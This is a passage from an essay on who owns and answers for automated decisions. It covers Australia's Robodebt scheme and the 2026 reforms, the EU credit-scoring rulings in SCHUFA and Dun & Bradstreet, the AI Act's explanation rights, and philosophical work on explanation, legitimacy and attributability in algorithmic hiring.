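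If the law in the invented benefit case treated the system's refusals as the chief executive's decisions, the worker would have a decision to appeal against and an official who had to answer for it. But few people would think she had judged his claim, because she had never seen his file. She would be like the minister who resigns over a refusal she knew nothing about. If a tribunal asked why the system had refused him, she could only pass on what her staff found out.

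She might still own the rule. If she chose the system's criteria and is prepared to defend them, she has made a value judgement, perhaps more openly than an officer whose standards are unstated. That may be enough where the criteria settle the matter, as when someone applies to register a business name that another company already has, but not where the law calls for judgement about the individual. The drafting guidance warns that a system may apply fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that officials should decide on their merits, and tells agencies to take legal advice before automating discretionary decisions. Deeming therefore makes someone answerable for the outcome, but she owns the decision only if she chose the criteria and the law allows them to settle the case.

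### Robodebt

Australia's worst experience with automated decisions was a welfare debt scheme called Robodebt. From 2016 the welfare agency's system compared people's benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. Huggins explains that the system spread this income evenly over the year, although the law required the agency to use what people had actually earned each fortnight. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so someone who was out of work from July to December and then earned $26,000 between January and June would appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including the months when she was properly claiming benefits. The agency presumed she owed money unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with records from six or more years earlier.

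The agency sent more than a million initial letters between July 2016 and April 2019. It stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, the same month a Federal Court order recorded that a debt calculated this way had no proper evidence behind it. In 2021 the court approved a settlement worth at least $1.8 billion. A Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful in July 2023. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher write for the Sydney university UTS (2026) that the scheme affected half a million people, eventually cost taxpayers about $2 billion, and contributed to self-harm in some cases.

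Social security law already had a deeming provision, which could attach an official's name to a debt but could not make the debt correct. Judges also could not have checked the interpretation of the law built into the system before the system went into use, because Australia's constitution allows federal courts to rule only on actual disputes.

### The reforms of 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. Progress has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Options for reform of automated decision-making legislation* sought public comment on the question in November 2024. In July 2026 the government tasked the Attorney-General with developing a framework for federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. The article also reported that the information regulator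 had examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

Meanwhile the government was extending automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities. Parliament passed the changes on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the computers' role as "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments. The bill's terms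 were much wider. As iTnews reported, it allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming "a state of mind". If Parliament can define a computer's output as a state of mind, the *Pintarich* majority's first requirement no longer prevents automation.

Santow and Sacher objected that the bill would let a computer decide what support a person needs, a question with no single right answer. They also objected to replacing the usual internal review of automated decisions with a power for the agency's chief executive to step in at their discretion. The government agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start and to commission an independent review of the law in 2029. Its later amendments, set out in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes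 to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), require the agency to tell people why they owe a debt, let them respond and explain any decision to recover it. These protections would have helped Robodebt's victims, but they don't apply to decisions about support.

In November 2025 the government made a classification tool mandatory for deciding how much aged care support older people receive at home. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the tool, even when someone's health had declined and the tool assigned a lower level of support. By July 2026 people had made 834 requests for internal review. The assessors had expertise and direct contact with the person, but less power over the outcome than the officer in the benefit case.

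On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to set one standard for the whole federal government. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complained that an algorithm had held "the final say" over aged care funding for most of a year. She dismissed the government's eventual remedy as damage control because it covered only "clearly incorrect" results. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) also reported her view that automation can handle routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people, leaving officials more time for complex cases.

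OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, describes the bill's main provisions. The bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks of automation in advance, give affected people a meaningful explanation and ensure that a person could override high-risk systems. The bill would also preserve existing routes of review and create a public register of systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would carry out audits.

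The bill's approach to discretion is nearly the opposite of the new NDIS law's. It would keep most discretionary judgements with people, as the *Pintarich* majority did, but would still allow automated decisions to be reviewed. Much would depend on the exceptions, and a private member's bill is unlikely to pass without government support. Pintarich himself might have gained little from it beyond, perhaps, an explanation of how the sentence about interest got into his letter. The summary includes no requirement that an agency honour a letter its computer got wrong.

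## Credit scoring in Europe: who decided, and what explanation is owed

The Australian tax office avoided being bound by its own letter by showing that no official had reached a conclusion. When a woman asked a German credit agency what lay behind her poor credit score, the agency used a different defence, that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the agency. In 2025 the same court ruled on how much such a company must explain, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

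Both cases depend on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's finances, health, reliability or other personal characteristics.

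Article 22 of the GDPR describes its rule on solely automated decisions as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

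Article 22 doesn't mention explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no rights. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but until 2025 it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private company that tells German businesses how likely consumers are to pay. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say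 which factors it had used or how much each one counted.

OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision about the person when it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To assess the score's effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

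They also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ about the logic of its scoring, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to tell her, but it generally would not know the logic. Two companies that divided the work could therefore avoid giving an explanation that one company doing all of it would have owed.

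The bank still has final authority over the loan on paper, since no one is refused until it acts on the score, but the CJEU looked at who shapes the outcome in practice. In the invented benefit case, the ruling would be like holding that the agency's system had refused the claim before the officer opened the file. This is close to the opposite of the *Pintarich* majority's approach, because SCHUFA could make a decision about OQ even if no one there had ever thought about her. The comparison is limited because the Australian judges were interpreting a power to waive interest, while the CJEU was interpreting a law written with computers in mind. Still, the European approach gave OQ an identifiable company that had to answer to her.

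The test depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site for legal commentary, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that nearly always follows it, and only information when it goes to a bank that doesn't. A high rate of agreement also doesn't show why a bank agrees, since a loan officer who studied every application and reached the same view as SCHUFA would produce the same figures as one who looked only at the score.

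Treating the agency as the decider also doesn't fully solve the borrower's problem, because SCHUFA's employees can correct OQ's score but can't lend her money.

The ruling did not ban credit scoring. German law already regulated it, for instance by requiring a recognised statistical method and forbidding scores calculated only from addresses. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether these rules gave the authorisation Article 22 requires, because they covered the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU explained that a national law must contain suitable safeguards and comply with the rest of the GDPR. As usual in such references, it left the national court to decide the case.

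### Dun & Bradstreet: an explanation that did not match the score

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer known as CK because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority told Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company challenged the order, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. CK then asked the Vienna city authorities to enforce the judgment. They refused because they thought the company had already told her enough, so she went to court again.

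*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an opinion by one of the CJEU's advisers, records the Vienna court's observation that the company had given CK very little information, and that this information suggested a particularly high credit rating. The court also noted that the profile the company had generated rated her as having no creditworthiness at all, not even enough for €10 a month. If that is right, the company's explanation was not faithful, because a high rating could not have led to the refusal. It was also worse for CK than silence, since she had no reason to dispute an assessment that appeared to be in her favour.

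An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended that the company give CK the personal data that went into her rating, the mathematical formula and a clear explanation of every value in it. The expert also recommended giving her identifiable details of at least 25 comparable people whom the company had rated at about the same time under the same rule. CK could then have checked the company's explanation, but those people would have lost some privacy.

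The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, according to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

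In an invented example, an agency starts everyone at 600 points. It deducts 80 for each unpaid bill on record and adds one for each month at the current address, up to 60. A phone company accepts anyone with at least 560 points. An applicant with one unpaid bill who moved house ten months ago scores 600 − 80 + 10 = 530, so the company turns her down.

The agency could tell her that she would have scored 610 without the bill, or 560 if she had lived at her address for another 30 months. She could then check whether the bill is hers and, if it is, work out how long she has to wait. She could have learned the same from this formula, but not easily from one with hundreds of terms. She still lacks a justification, because she doesn't know why moving house should count against her or whether people who move often are worse at paying their bills.

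The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but CK would have trouble telling whether a short, readable account was faithful. The CJEU gave priority to understanding the explanation rather than checking it, which had been the expert's priority. A court can at least check a fixed formula by rerunning the calculation, but it is much harder to tell whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones.

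Courts and regulators can do some of this checking when a company claims its methods are trade secrets. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information that would reveal such secrets, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that wants to keep something secret must now show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. SCHUFA had made that decision itself when it withheld its weights from OQ.

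The Vienna court had pointed out that if only a judge sees the details, the person concerned may be unable to check them or use them to contest the decision. A judge might also overlook a mistake about CK's life that she would have spotted at once. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the ruling.

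### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Two articles of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply even when a person makes the final decision. They concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard its output, override it or stop the system. These requirements help a loan officer depart from the system's output, but they don't require anyone to explain the decision to the applicant.

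Under Article 86, the organisation using the system owes the explanation. If a bank bases a decision on such a system's output, anyone it significantly affects can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only if the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

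Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed many of the Act's requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. For AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk because they are part of regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

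The amendments did not change the date for Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. It may be of little use before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed until then. The European Union also exempted high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86, so a bank could keep using an older scoring system without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. The regulation did not amend the GDPR, so loan applicants will probably depend on the two CJEU rulings for some time.

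### Lazar: the powerful must show that their power is legitimate

The CJEU required explanations for the practical reason that people need them to challenge automated decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a more political reason in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), a draft written for a workshop in political philosophy. He thinks the duty to explain is owed to the whole community.

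Lazar starts with power. He says someone has power over you if they can shape your prospects, options or attitudes and you cannot do the same to them. A credit agency has this power over borrowers even though it lends no money. Software can also concentrate power among fewer people. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, which American courts have used to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

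Besides using power for good ends, those who hold it must use it in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy. They must stay within set limits, follow rules that people know in advance and treat like cases alike. People must be able to challenge what power-holders decide and ultimately replace them. Power-holders also need proper authority, which on his view comes from the people subject to their power, usually through democratic processes. Many other philosophers would discuss both procedure and authority under the heading of legitimacy.

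Lazar then argues that the people who authorise power must be able to tell whether its holders meet these standards. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens could never find out whether it was doing so legitimately. They could not hold officials to account for breaking the rules, because they would not know when it happened. He also appeals to equality: officials have power over citizens, but citizens recover some standing by setting the terms on which officials may use it. This control means little if citizens cannot see how officials use their power.

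The conclusion is that the powerful must explain their decisions, including any software they relied on, in a way that reasonably competent members of the community can understand. This duty doesn't apply when a goal is so important that it justifies acting without legitimacy or authority, or when a decision, such as whom to give a present to, is a person's own business.

On this view, SCHUFA could not fulfil its duty by writing to OQ. The public would need to know how the scoring works in general and whether it complies with the law, though arguably not why OQ's own score was low. It is less clear where a private company that nobody voted for gets its authority. Lazar says that the political community must at least license the use of power. A statute on credit scoring might do that, as long as people can find out whether the company obeys it.

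People who judge authority purely by its results will reject the claim that good ends are not enough. The example of the secret state is unlikely to change their minds, since its citizens are well governed. They may still want credit agencies to disclose how they work, because an agency that can hide its methods can also hide its mistakes. But they would value the disclosure as evidence, and a reliable outside audit might serve just as well.

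### Vredenburgh: explanations as a means of self-defence

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) bases the duty to explain on the needs of the people a decision affects. She compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who dies without learning what he is accused of. Her modern example is Washington, DC, which in 2009 introduced a secret and complex model for evaluating teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain those results. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

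Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes. The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to tell those who make the rules about their interests and values, to plan their lives around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfair treatment. Planning also depends on accountability, because an uncorrected mistake can ruin something a person has worked towards for years.

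The applicant with 530 points could use all these abilities. If the agency tells her about the unpaid bill, she can dispute it. If she knows that the agency counts time at an address, she can put off moving again. She can also complain that this rule punishes tenants whose landlords evict them.

The right applies to hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid. Vredenburgh says that people have a strong interest in fair access to credit in societies where their plans depend on owning property. A €10 phone contract seems easier to do without, and CK could presumably have tried another operator, but she would still depend on the same agency's scores if the other operators buy from it too.

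Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers causal explanations and justifications, which she calls normative explanations, and both have to refer to the rules. A credit applicant would learn how the rules led to her score and what justifies those rules. She would not need to know what anyone was thinking, so a company can provide the explanation even when software calculated the score. That would satisfy Vredenburgh's right, but it would not show that anybody owned the decision.

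Credit agencies may object that people who know the rules will game them, for instance by keeping an old address on file to gain extra points. This is a serious problem for fraud checks that work only if people don't know about them. It is a weaker reason for secrecy about factors such as unpaid bills, because lenders want people to pay their bills. Vredenburgh argues that the overall drawbacks of the right to explanation she defends are tolerable.

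Lazar sees her argument as complementary to his own. She argues that people have rights when institutions make decisions about them, while he argues that the powerful have a duty to the political community. The difference matters for the question of whether legitimacy has to be visible at all.

### Can power be legitimate if nobody can tell?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that legitimacy can be intransparent. He calls legitimacy transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether an institution has it. They need not actually know, just as someone who doesn't know the capital of the Gambia can look it up. Brinkmann thinks that legitimacy is probably not transparent on our best theories of it.

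Brinkmann admits that the idea is uncomfortable. In his opening example, Anthony's country conscripts him to fight in a war that is just, but for reasons only top politicians and diplomats know. Anthony has looked hard for a justification and has no way of finding one. Brinkmann agrees that making him fight seems morally troubling, but doesn't think such cases show that legitimacy must always be transparent.

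His more direct argument begins with injustice. A talented working-class student of colour goes to an elite college, where his tutors treat him more harshly than his classmates, and the classmates exclude and denigrate him. His work suffers and he drops out. The dean, who is not openly prejudiced, sees only demanding teachers and harmless banter. Everyone, perhaps including the student, concludes that he lacked the talent. The college has treated him unjustly, yet some of the people involved cannot know it. Brinkmann argues that injustice can deprive an institution of legitimacy, so people who cannot tell a just institution from one that merely looks just may also be unable to know whether it is legitimate.

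His second, less direct argument is that legitimacy can play a critical role in our practical thinking, and that this role sometimes requires legitimacy to be hidden from us. The argument from injustice is more relevant to credit scoring. The rule about addresses might disadvantage one ethnic group without anyone intending it. CK could receive a perfect explanation of her own score and never notice such a pattern, because it would appear only in data about thousands of people.

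If Lazar means that ordinary citizens must be able to rule out every hidden injustice, hardly any institution could meet his requirement, even those run entirely by people. A more modest version still stands. The dean cannot see the injustice because of his own blind spots, whereas OQ could not see SCHUFA's weights because SCHUFA refused to show them to her. Brinkmann shows that legitimacy can depend on facts people cannot discover, but it doesn't follow that a company may conceal facts it could easily disclose. Lazar also uses "procedural legitimacy" to mean keeping to limits and procedures, and it is usually easier to find out whether an agency broke a rule than whether the whole system is just.

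The possibility of hidden injustice is a reason to disclose more, but letters to individual applicants are the wrong way to do it. Vredenburgh proposes that experts explain, free of charge, how a system affects the population as a whole. With that information, experts might notice that the address rule harms one group, which no single applicant could see.

Brinkmann's objection applies less to Vredenburgh's own argument, which requires that people know the rules and can correct mistakes, but not that they can judge whether the whole institution is legitimate. Even if an agency were legitimate in ways that nobody could confirm, the applicant would still need to know about the unpaid bill.

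Brinkmann's argument is most useful to people who judge authority by its results. Brinkmann notes that critics distrust such theories because people often can't tell which arrangement produces the best results. If legitimacy does not have to be transparent, this objection fails, and so does Raz's requirement that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. A very accurate credit agency could then be legitimate even if no borrower could confirm its accuracy. Legislators deciding whether to give it authority would still need some evidence that it was accurate.

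### An explanation without the means to contest

An explanation can be faithful and clear and still leave a person no better off. If the inspector had told Josef K. the charge and the court had then refused to hear him, he would have known the charge but still died. Bovens would not call this accountability, because nobody could have imposed consequences on the court. CK's experience was less extreme, but more than five years after she won her case in 2019, judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

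Neither Lazar nor Vredenburgh claims that explanations are sufficient. Lazar includes the power to challenge decisions in his definition of procedural legitimacy, and Vredenburgh says only that explanations are typically necessary for self-advocacy. The objection that explanations are not enough applies better to Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation but does not itself let them contest the decision. The GDPR goes further by combining information about the logic behind a decision with a right to human intervention.

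One could also reverse the objection and ask why people need an explanation if they can contest the decision without one. Suppose anyone with a low score could get a quick, free reassessment from a competent person who had not seen the score. Many applicants would probably prefer this to a letter explaining their score, and it would help those who cannot follow even a simple explanation. Vredenburgh has to show that explanations protect people better than such alternatives. She has a good case, because people use the reasons they receive to decide whether to appeal and what evidence to bring. CK could hardly have corrected a poor rating while she believed it was excellent. A reassessment also comes too late for someone who wants to know beforehand whether moving house will damage her score.

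An explanation and a right to contest may not be enough for a person whose complaint is about the rule itself. If the applicant's unpaid bill is genuine and the agency has added up her points correctly, a human reviewer applying the same rules would also arrive at 530. She thinks it unfair to penalise people for moving house, but her right to contest the decision about her gives her no obvious way to change the rule for everyone. To do that, she would have to persuade the agency, a regulator or parliament, and they would want to know how the rule affects borrowers in general. The public explanation that Lazar demands would help her more with this than any letter about her own score.

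## Ranked job applicants: when a human's decision is not the human's own

A credit applicant who dislikes the rule about house moves can at least blame the agency that chose it. In hiring, the person who makes the decision may not have chosen the rule or even seen it. Suppose two people apply for a job, and the employer's software scores each on an aptitude test and on experience. The software weights the test at 0.6 and experience at 0.4, so applicant A, who scores 90 on the test and 50 on experience, gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

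| Applicant | Test | Experience | Total (test 0.6, experience 0.4) | Total (test 0.4, experience 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 74 | 66 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 70 | 75 |

A wins by 74 to 70, but B wins by 75 to 66 if the weights are reversed. B also wins with equal weights, by 72.5 to 70. A wins only if the test counts for more than about 54 per cent of the total.

The recruiter sees A's name at the top of the list, reads both files, finds no mistakes and offers A the job. She has final authority over the offer and could have chosen B. But the result depended on how much a test matters compared with experience, and she never considered that. An engineer at the software company may have picked the weights, or a program may have worked them out from the employer's past hires, in which case perhaps nobody considered the question.

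### Whose values the decision reflects

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a recruiter, Susan, who has many applications for one job. If she read them all herself, she would judge the applicants by what she values on her company's behalf, and these judgements would make the decision hers. She wants a balance of men and women but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses software that ranks the applicants and recommends some of them. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education, or whether or how it accounts for her commitment to diversity. If she follows its advice, she still formally makes the decision, but it reflects her judgement much less.

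Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool relies on values that significantly influence the outcome and its user has not endorsed those values as her own. Both conditions held when the recruiter hired A. If A had beaten B on the test and on experience, any sensible weights would have ranked A first, and it would hardly have mattered who chose them.

Zeiser thinks this is a problem of attributability more than of accountability, where accountability means finding someone it would be fair to blame or punish. B could complain about the recruiter, the recruiter's manager could discipline her, and a court could order the company to pay compensation. All of that could happen without settling whose judgement put the test ahead of experience. The question remains even if nobody made an error, because a system can rely on correct facts and still weigh them differently from the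 person using it.

A recruiter who followed a written company policy of weighting the test at 0.6 would also be applying someone else's priorities. But she would know the policy and could object to it, and the managers who wrote it could defend it. Zeiser accepts that people cannot avoid relying on other people's judgements, and leaves open which decisions need to belong to the individual who makes them. For many jobs it may be enough that somebody in the company has chosen the weights and will stand by them.

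Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a firm that trains a system on its hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override the system's shortlist, and the firm can name whoever signed off on each decision, but nobody has exercised judgement about what counts as merit. Walton lists five points at which someone has to exercise judgement: setting the system's purpose, setting standards for its output, checking that output, accepting it and deciding the final form of the result. Managers could take responsibility for defining merit, and the recruiter for accepting a particular ranking.

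Even if we judge authority by results, ownership may still be necessary when the people the system recommends turn out to be good at their jobs, because the company first has to decide what being good at the job means. Applicants with high test scores might sell more in their first year while experienced applicants stay longer, and the company cannot work out which it should prefer from sales figures alone.

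Zeiser considers three remedies. The first is to show users the values in the system so that they can endorse or reject them. The second is to let users adjust the system to their own values, for instance by setting the weights. The ranking would then be the recruiter's own, but two recruiters at the same company could rank the same applicants differently, which is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike.

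In the third remedy, the system supplies only information and people do the weighing. The recruiter would see the four scores and no totals. Zeiser's example is medical software that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous and leaves the doctor and patient to decide whether to remove or monitor it. This helps, but the information also depends on value judgements. Somebody decided what the aptitude test should measure and whether ten years of part-time work counts as ten years' experience. Zeiser therefore suggests that ownership may be a matter of degree. The recruiter owns more of the decision if she weighs the scores herself, and still more if she knows how the employer arrived at them.

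### The older responsibility gap

The philosophical debate about responsibility for AI began with machines that nobody fully controls. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode. An instruction manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the product will behave.

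Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

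Ranking A and B involves no such loss of control, because the weights are fixed, anyone who knows them can predict the result exactly, and the recruiter can reject it. She could fully control whom she hires and still not own the judgement that decided the hire.

Some philosophers deny that Matthias's gap exists. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, report Daniel Tigard's argument that we already hold pet owners responsible for damage they neither controlled nor foresaw. Bleher and Braun think that gaps can occur but are not inevitable, and that they result from badly managing situations in which several people could be responsible. In a German hospital, for example, the attending doctor, the medical director and the hospital may all have to answer for the same bad outcome, depending on their contracts.

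These replies work well for compensation, since a lift company could agree to pay for whatever its lifts do, but they don't help with ownership of a decision. If a man's dog digs up the neighbour's flowers, he didn't decide to dig them up, even though he may have to pay for them.

### Why the person in charge may need the system's reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues also discuss hiring, but focus on blame. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects a Black woman called April because a system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Baum and colleagues argue that he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he was in no position to know he was doing so. They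 compare him to someone who switches on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting somebody to be responsible. A manager who might face blame has an incentive to be careful, and April deserves someone who can admit the wrong and apologise. The developers are often a poor choice for this role, because many people contribute to such a system and none of them may be able to foresee a particular biased result. They may have built a system that discriminates less than any possible alternative but still fails in a few unusual cases. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision, and that this person needs an explanation of the recommendation.

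Baum and colleagues develop the argument through a disagreement between Herbert and the system. Herbert has read the ten best applications and put April in his top three. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep considering her. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, such as that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that, without explanations, such a system is pointless when it agrees with Herbert and undermines his responsibility when it disagrees.

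The first half of this dilemma is too strong. Agreement from an independent source can reasonably make Herbert more confident, and Susan uses her system mainly because she lacks the time to read everything. The second half is more persuasive, though Herbert could sometimes settle the matter by comparing his past record with the system's. Baum and colleagues accept this but point out that the two records may be equally good, and that it is hard to establish who has picked the best applicants. Instead of guessing, Herbert could also interview April or ask a colleague to read her application. If he does neither, he may be to blame for deciding without finding out more, even if not for discriminating.

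The explanation Herbert needs would list the information the system used and show whether each item counted for or against April, and how strongly. He could then tell whether he disputes the facts or the weight the system gives them. For A and B, the explanation would be that A got 54 points from the test and 20 from experience, while B got 36 from the test and 34 from experience. The recruiter could accept all four scores and still think the test counts for too much.

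Baum and colleagues doubt that explaining how different data would have changed the result is enough, though the CJEU suggested this kind of explanation for credit scores. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system would have recommended April if her mother had not. The system might treat the bribe as only cancelling the value of her degree, or it might also count the bribe against her as a sign of bad character. Herbert could agree with one of these judgements and reject the other, but he cannot tell from the explanation which one the recommendation depended on.

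Many systems are too complex for anyone to find such reasons by inspecting them directly. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases and explaining that instead. The explanation is accurate only to the extent that the simpler model matches the original. Zeiser adds that knowing which information affected a result is not enough to determine whether it should have. A heat map can show doctors which part of a scan influenced a diagnosis, but they still have to judge whether that part was medically relevant.

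### Adopting a judgement afterwards

Suppose the recruiter first learns about the weights when B asks for feedback. She thinks about the job, which involves constantly learning new software, and decides that the test should indeed count for more than experience. It is not obvious whether the decision to hire A is now hers.

On Zeiser's view, the recruiter needs actual insight into the system's priorities, even if she shared them all along. Zeiser builds on an idea that the philosopher Robin Zheng discusses in connection with unconscious bias: we can more readily attribute biased behaviour to someone who would approve of the bias if she knew about it than to someone who would reject it. Hypothetical approval seems to count for something there, but it is reasonable to ask more of the recruiter, because a bias is part of a person's own thinking, while the weights came from somebody else. If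 hypothetical approval were enough, she would own the hiring decisions of every stranger who shared her priorities.

Her later approval is real, but the faithful explanation of why she hired A is still that she went by the list. She can now justify the choice, though, and if she can still reverse it, letting it stand is a further decision that reflects her judgement, like that of the pilots who left Autoland engaged. If A has already signed a contract that the company cannot cancel, the recruiter is only agreeing with a decision she can no longer change, as any bystander could.

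This kind of adoption can be too easy. Either set of weights can be reasonably defended, and someone who has already made an offer has a motive to find the arguments that support it. A better check would be to ask the recruiter for her weights before she sees the ranking. If she said the two scores should count about equally, she might later accept a weight of 0.6 for the test as close enough, although equal weights would have given the job to B. To adopt the judgement properly, she has to know both the weights and how close the result was. The software could tell her that B would come first if the test counted for less than 54 per cent.

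People in senior jobs have always approved work that others prepared, and an arbitrator who signs an award drafted by AI does something similar. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that such approval goes wrong when important assumptions, doubts and objections disappear before the work reaches the approver. This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst might note that A's lead depends on the weights, an AI system might leave this out of its summary, and the recruiter might then read only that A is the stronger applicant.

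Hill thinks that evidence about how well a system performs and where it fails may be enough for a person to approve a decision, even if they don't understand the system. A detailed explanation is no use if it is lost before it reaches that person. This is a theory about when approval is well founded, and Hill does not test it. It also sets a lower standard than Zeiser's. The recruiter could have excellent evidence that the ranking is reliable, and so be justified in approving it, without having considered whether a test should count for more than experience.

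### Whether people with the last word use it

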